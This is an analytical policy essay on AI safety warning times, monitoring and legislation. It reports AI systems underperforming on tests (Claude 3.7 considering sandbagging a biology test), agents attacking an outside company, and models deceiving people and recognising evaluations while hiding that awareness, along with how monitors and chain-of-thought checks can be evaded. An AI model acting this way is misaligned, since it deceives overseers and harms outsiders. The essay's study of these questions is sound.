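Claude was judging Claude, so the result calls for some caution. The jump may also overstate the underlying change, because the figure counts only tasks that cross a threshold. If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it at once. By August, over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, so many more tasks could cross the threshold too.

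Even if those tasks went from taking 26% of the staff's time to taking none, that alone would make research only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic seems to have sped up by more than that. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises an outside analysis that found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Faster collaboration on the remaining tasks could account for the difference, but so could more chips or more staff.

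That analysis came from METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion.

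Agents did much worse when researchers gave them a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would any submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

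The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested those ideas on small datasets, some synthetic, and treated the failures as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

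The study, part of a project called CRUX, is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Several of the researchers have publicly doubted that AI will soon automate research. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

A newer study, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026), had two AI models review five papers by autonomous agents. Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop, which has a lower bar than a conference's main programme. Muse Wonder was stricter and rated none good enough for the main programme. Both gave fairly high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty. AI reviewers are a weaker check than the human experts in the CRUX study, but they raised much the same complaints.

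Anthropic's figure and the CRUX result are compatible. An agent can lead a quarter of a laboratory's tasks and still fail at a complete project, because in the laboratory a person has usually chosen the task and can stop the agent when it reaches a dead end. The CRUX result is good evidence that the loop had not closed by the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence about the summer of 2027, because Claude's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months and the companies have already released stronger models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly, partly to get early warning.

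AI could also speed up the building of safeguards, as the automated researchers that corrected faults in other models suggest. But it would probably not speed up legislatures or treaty talks nearly as much. Suppose AI makes both AI progress and safeguard-building k times faster, while agreement takes as long as before. The condition becomes

A + B/k ≤ W/k, or kA + B ≤ W

with W still measured at the old pace. With one year to agree and four to build, doubling the pace raises the warning people need from 5 years to 6, and a fivefold speed-up raises it to 9. The faster everything else goes, the more each year of argument costs.

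### Whether anyone would see the warning

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

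Limited capability is the least durable reason for calling a risk low, because every laboratory is trying to make its models more capable. A later model could behave the same way on every test and still be much more dangerous, so anyone waiting for behaviour to get worse would miss the increase in danger.

METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public would therefore probably have recognised a problem later than METR did.

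Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, makes warning signs even harder to see. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A rough calculation illustrates how much this could weaken a good test result. Imagine a misaligned model that never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognised no tests, its chance of passing 100 of them would be 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so a perfect record would be excellent evidence that the model was not of this kind. If it recognised 96% of them, it would misbehave in only 0.4% of tests, and its chance of passing all 100 would be 0.996^100, or about 67%. The developer would then need around 2,600 tests to learn as much as from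 100 tests the model couldn't recognise.

The calculation is too harsh because it treats 96% as a recognition rate, and considering that something might be a test is weaker than concluding that it is one. A model that was equally suspicious in real use might also behave equally well there. But suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. In July, Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people while reasoning that they were simulated.

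Developers can't measure how often a model recognises a test just by counting how often it says so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites British tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI couldn't rule out that they had behaved well because they recognised the tests.

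The written reasoning that revealed so much about the July agents may also become less useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor it through its reasoning. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

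Evidence gives warning only if someone finds it, and some problems have gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, according to IT之家, and about 50 of those reach a person. Other software checks the rest, which may be adequate for clumsy failures but is a risk if the monitor and the agent share a blind spot. Anthropic did not find one of its break-ins, from January 2026, until August. If people have only three years' warning, a seven-month delay like that would use up almost a fifth of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, notes that a gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months.

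Other evidence suggests that people would get some warning. Jordan Taylor, one of the AISI researchers, has written in a personal capacity that people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things, for instance by reading their reasoning or because the AIs admit it. He also thinks oversight may be on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. The July incidents support both points. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, and the agents had written down what they were doing in great detail. Agents like these would very likely give people a warning, but a system that was more dangerous because it was better at concealment might not.

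### Whether anyone would act on it

The July incidents were about as clear a warning as we are likely to get, with a named victim and thousands of pages of the agents' own reasoning. The response to them is the best available evidence of how quickly people act on such a warning.

The organisations that ran the tests moved quickly on matters within their control. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them, and it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of AI models tampering with an organisation's systems or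 decisions from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. By then the company was making heavy internal use of a model more capable than Mythos 5.

Governments were slower to decide. On 30 September, the US Senate held a hearing on "Rogue AI", where METR's president described what investigators had observed (Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Britain's prime minister promised on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Three weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. It invited developers to help write better ones and stated that AISI was not trying to mandate anything.

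This record gives some support to people who want to wait. The harm was limited, and AISI changed its practices within about two months. Boaz Barak expected failures to grow gradually and people to learn from them, and that expectation looks reasonable so far.

But AISI could make its changes without anyone else's consent. Where a safeguard needed several companies or a legislature, the result after two or three months was a hearing and a promise to work on standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier development, which no single company can deliver. Two months is very little time for a government, so it would be unfair to call this a failure, but it suggests that A will often be the larger problem. A is also the part AI is least likely to speed up.

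The repairs were also suited to the incidents that had just occurred. Restricting internet access works well against an agent that goes online during a test, but it would do much less against an agent that has legitimate access and has learned to behave until no one is watching.

### Agreeing in advance

Companies and governments can use if-then commitments to try to settle the debate over safeguards before a warning arrives. They decide in advance what evidence will trigger which safeguard. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for these commitments in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, gave the example of a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a developer finds that its model can do this, it must make sure that customers cannot easily get such help.

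Such a commitment is attractive in a dispute like this one because the parties don't have to agree on a forecast. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is 30 years away can accept a strict rule that applies only when a model passes a threshold, since they don't expect that to happen for decades. If the system works, A falls almost to zero once the evidence arrives.

B still holds. In the illustrative case with three years' warning, the safeguard would be a year late even with a prior agreement. A promise to use secure data centres or trained inspectors does little good if nobody has started building the centres or training the inspectors.

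The greater weakness is that people may disagree about whether the "if" has happened. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is automating research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low.

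More testing may not settle such a dispute. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best tests of research ability have saturated, which means that models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. Someone then has to judge whether the threshold has been crossed, and under a voluntary commitment that is usually the company that would be worse off if the answer were yes. The company can also change the threshold, which makes its commitment less binding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report, though the new threshold may well be better than the old one.

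One remedy is to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for help with weapons. An independent referee would also help, provided the company can't redact the evidence the referee needs to reach a verdict.

Neither remedy deals with a model that deliberately underperforms to stay below the threshold. The biology test that Claude 3.7 considered failing on purpose was a small if-then commitment, since a high score was supposed to prevent the model's deployment. Claude 3.7 dropped the idea, but a more persistent model might not. Triggers are therefore safer when they also depend on facts the model can't influence by underperforming, such as how much computing power went into its training or which systems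 its operators let it control.

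## What early preparation costs, and which measures both sides accept

People who prepare early have to adopt safeguards before they know whether they will need them. They have to spend money on inspectors and tests, delay products, and restrict research. Safeguards that limit who may build powerful AI also give more power to the few who are still allowed to build it.

A badly written rule can discourage safety. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against laws that distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others. Under such a law, a company that restrains its agent with delays, spending limits and sampled audits could face the same paperwork as one that uses no restraints. Good rules can have the opposite effect. It was unclear how American liability law applied to small drones until the Federal Aviation Administration set clear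 rules in 2016, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly.

### Four groups of resilience policies

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to prediction because they doubt that anyone can work out AI's risks before people use it. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
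- building the capacity for later defences, through research on risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government and international cooperation;
- direct measures that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI;
- measures that help if AI stays a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as openly released models, more competition, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators in place of one.

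They describe all the policies as "no regret" except the group with open models and competition, and hope that experts with very different forecasts can agree on the "no regret" ones. They would also pursue open models and competition, but cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently.

Calling these policies "no regret" is a little too strong, since a transparency rule costs money and a published defence can help a later model get past it. But unlike most AI policies, they help under either forecast.

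Releasing open models would be much harder to reverse than the other measures in its group. A government can merge two regulators or stop subsidising a competitor, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that are easy to correct therefore counts against openly releasing the most capable models, even for someone who thinks AI will probably remain a normal technology.

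### A few guarded models or many

Nonproliferation includes export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on releasing weights. It is an obvious policy for anyone who expects a superintelligent adversary, because governments can watch five developers much more closely than five thousand.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting AI development to a few developers would make society more fragile. In the 2000s, worms spread through huge numbers of computers because so many ran Microsoft Windows and had the same flaws. If most banks and hospitals relied on one AI model, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit it against all of them. A leak of the model's weights would also do more damage if society had counted on keeping them secret and neglected its other defences. And only the developers' own staff would have the access that safety research needs.

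Narayanan and Kapoor also think some centralised safeguards would give AI the power that people fear. A developer that wants its model to judge whether a request is malicious has a reason to let the model read the user's search history and other private data. They would rather the model had less access and the user's organisation made the decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the people who would control AI. Defending against a superintelligence means concentrating that control, and whoever has it can use it for their own ends. The two consider such abuse more likely than a machine takeover, so they want to spread the power more widely.

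One reply is that wide availability means more systems could go wrong. Suppose each organisation that runs a powerful model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 0.5% with 5 organisations and about 63% with 1,000.

That comparison is misleading if a failure hurts only the people who rely on the failed model. Whether five organisations each serve a fifth of the economy or 1,000 each serve a thousandth, the average damage would be the same, 0.1% of the economy per year. But with 1,000 organisations, each failure would be small enough for people to survive and learn from. If instead a failed system can do the same damage to outsiders however few customers it has, the average damage is 200 times as high with 1,000 organisations as with five.

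So the choice depends on how far the damage from one failure can spread. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about a bad medical scheduling system. The case for limiting access is much stronger for a system that attacks strangers' computers, and OpenAI's agents did attack a company that wasn't running their test. Having many different organisations may also protect people less than it seems to. A thousand of them might all use versions of the same three models, and Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

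Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation can't be enforced for long, because the knowledge is already widespread, training gets cheaper and criminals ignore licences. They may well be right, but a limit that eventually fails could still provide a year or two of lead time.

### How likely the adversary has to be

A simple calculation with invented units shows how the cost of a safeguard affects the case for building it. Suppose an AI adversary would cause a loss of 100, and preparation would avert 30% of that loss. If the adversary appears with probability p, preparation saves 30p on average. It is worth its cost C when

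30p > C, or p > C/30

A measure that costs 2 is therefore worth taking if the probability is above about 7%, and one that costs 10 only if it is above about 33%. Someone who thinks the probability is 15% can consistently support the first measure and oppose the second.

Most measures also do some good or harm if no adversary appears. If that effect is worth G, the condition becomes

30p + (1 − p)G > C

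| Invented measure | Cost | Loss averted if the adversary appears | Effect if it doesn't | Pays if the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 2 | 30 | 0 | above 7% |
| Expensive | 10 | 30 | 0 | above 33% |
| Cheap, and also prevents ordinary accidents | 2 | 30 | +3 | anything, even zero |
| Cheap, but concentrates power | 2 | 30 | −10 | above 30% |
| Expensive but very effective | 10 | 90 | 0 | above 11% |

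The measure that prevents ordinary accidents is fully a "no regret" policy, because it would be worth having even if nobody ever built a hostile AI. The measure that concentrates power illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. The probability of hostile AI needed to justify it is more than four times as high once we count the harm it does in a world without such an AI.

### Whether the ranking survives without probabilities

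Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI because they think AI risk has neither a reference class (a set of similar past events) nor a precise model to calculate from. Forecasters can only report personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Two forecasters who put the risk at 1% and 50% would disagree about every measure in the table except the one that is worthwhile at any probability.

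They don't trust the other inputs either. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits people lose when a policy restricts AI. Even the direction of a policy's effect may be unknown, and if nonproliferation made a catastrophe more likely, no probability of catastrophe would justify it. They also object on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. It isn't clear how to put a number on breaking that principle.

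This is a strong argument against using a forecast of, say, 12% to approve one measure and reject another. But people who disagree about the probability and size of the disaster can still agree to start with the cheap measure, because its threshold remains the lower one. Each threshold is the cost divided by the loss averted, so a larger catastrophe lowers all of them in proportion. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the cheap measure would be worthwhile at probabilities above 0.7% and the expensive one above 3.3%.

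The order depends more on how well the measures work. If the cheap measure averted only 5% of the loss of 100, it would need a probability above 40% to be worthwhile, and the expensive one would come first. Researchers can test effectiveness more easily than they can predict an adversary. For example, they can plant a fault in a model and see whether outside evaluators find it.

How far to go depends on the probability. At 10%, the very effective measure in the table loses 1 unit on average and the cheap one gains 1. At 20%, the very effective one gains 8 and the cheap one gains 4. A development ban resembles the very effective measure, since its supporters think it would prevent most of the loss and everyone agrees it would be expensive. A ban would be hard to judge without at least a rough estimate of the probability, which may be why bans divide people so much more than incident reporting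 does.

Narayanan and Kapoor's test is that a policy should do no harm even if its assumptions are wrong. Applied strictly, it would also rule out fire insurance, which costs money every year and usually pays nothing. Homeowners make a rough judgment about the chance of a fire whether they buy insurance or not. The test works well for finding measures to start with, but it can't show that all other measures are a waste.

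### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's side met the *AI 2027* side at a workshop, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought some of the participants together to write a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November.

The group agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations miss. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on alignment as their last line of defence, and nobody should give an AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it turns out to be misaligned. These precautions are close to planning for a strategic adversary, although half the group doesn't expect one.

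Both sides would keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. They also want developers to disclose their safety measures, governments to hire people who understand the technology, and the law to protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. They think rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, so they want the public to learn quickly about capabilities, safety incidents and test results.

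The two sides still disagree about whether controls other than alignment would hold against superhuman AI, and about whether automated research would cause an explosion in capability or run into outside limits, such as a shortage of real-world data. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think a laboratory can produce strong AGI just by enlarging its models, because the system would have to learn from the world. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the arrival of strong AGI.

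*AI 2027* is also more open than Narayanan to eventually handing important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe. Narayanan objects to AI-run companies even if the AI is perfectly aligned.

Some of the group's shared forecasts have held up poorly. The group expected that AI would not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, but OpenAI's agents worked for days in July 2026. This doesn't undermine the shared policies, which were meant to make sense under either forecast, but it does make them more urgent. The bigger weakness is that the Asterisk article calls for audits without specifying who could stop a developer that failed one.

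### Which measures have support from both sides

| Measure | AI as normal technology | Case for early safeguards | How a deceptive model could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | For | For | By hiding the incident |
| Whistleblower protection | For | For | By deceiving the staff as well |
| Outside evaluation | For | For | By behaving well in tests |
| Power to halt a model | Depends on the evidence required | For | By keeping that evidence from appearing |
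| Licences to build or release models | Mostly against | Often for | By passing the licensing test |
| Development ban | Against | Divided | By hiding abilities that would put it under the ban |

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are the easiest measures to defend, because they also help with careless companies and ordinary faults. They would have been useful in July even if every agent had been honest. Outside evaluation has the same broad support but is easier to deceive, so it is more useful when evaluators can inspect training records and the company's internal use of the model than when they can only ask the model questions.

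Narayanan and Kapoor object to licences for AI models as a form of nonproliferation, but that objection doesn't apply to licences for evaluators. Requiring auditors to be competent and independent leaves any company free to build a model. A power to halt a particular model on evidence that others can check also fits their principle about controversial beliefs better than a ban on a whole class of models does.

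### Who could halt a model

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

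The draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) would give independent evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to please the laboratory.

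The main rival to Anthropic's draft bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the Act sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. He thinks Anthropic's draft handles company security, containment failures and automated research better. But under that draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Critics complained that the draft didn't also require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

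Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the government should take down a dangerous model first and debate the decision afterwards, since some mistakes can't be undone. He also wrote that the government had already done something like this informally with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that this had done lasting damage to relations with American allies.

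Mowshowitz's example supports both sides, because it shows that halting a model can be expensive and that a government without a formal power to do so may improvise one. A short emergency halt followed by a quick court hearing would limit both problems, because a court could soon lift a mistaken order.

The draft is still not law, and Anthropic has backed away from parts of it. On 7 December 2026, *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”*, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Dario Amodei had admitted the draft would have overridden state law too broadly. He promised Anthropic's support for internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and safety-based limits on releasing models. He now wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed.

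Both camps could support the assessments, audits and evaluator access. The waiting periods are more controversial because Kapoor and colleagues don't want to rely mainly on a slowdown. Someone who shares their view could still accept a short wait if evaluators used it to test the new model.

States are also considering stricter rules. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

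### Which laws allow for a model that deceives its testers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter. Developers that sign it agree to test their most capable models with methods that minimise the risk of the model deceiving the evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming. They also agree to consider whether a model might resist changes to its goals or collude with other AI systems.

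The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce those duties from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code calls for the best available methods, but these still can't reliably detect whether a model has recognised a test.

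California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A reportable incident includes a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law therefore covers models that deceive their own developers, but the duty to report only helps after somebody has noticed the deception. As Hashim explains, both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override SB 53, so the deception clause could lose its effect unless Congress wrote an equivalent.

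A federal bill also addresses deception by AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Its text on congress.wiki defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive the people who design or operate it.

Anthropic's draft lists evading control as one of three grounds for blocking a model. But the government would depend heavily on evaluators to detect it, since, as Mowshowitz notes, they would probably be its only source of information inside a laboratory. If a model fooled them, the Commerce Department would have little evidence to present in court. Evaluators with an employee's access would be harder to fool, so adding Amodei's December promise to the text would improve the draft considerably.

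Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes furthest in treating AI as a possible adversary. It would outlaw systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would halt advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would then monitor leading models throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. Companies that broke the ban could be dissolved, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

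The definition also covers systems that people could easily modify to exhibit the forbidden abilities, so the ban can apply to a model that hides them. A tester who suspected deliberate underperformance could retrain the model briefly and see whether its scores rose. The provision is useful, but it depends on someone knowing which abilities to look for.

The breadth of the bill's definition is also its main problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous abilities that would bring a system under the ban, so the ban could cover systems far less capable than a superintelligence. A law meant for a future adversary could take away tools that people already use, and it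 would do far more harm than a narrow ban.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that the bill faced long odds in Congress, though employees of several leading AI companies had endorsed it. It has not passed, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors introduce it again. In November, according to Reason, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.
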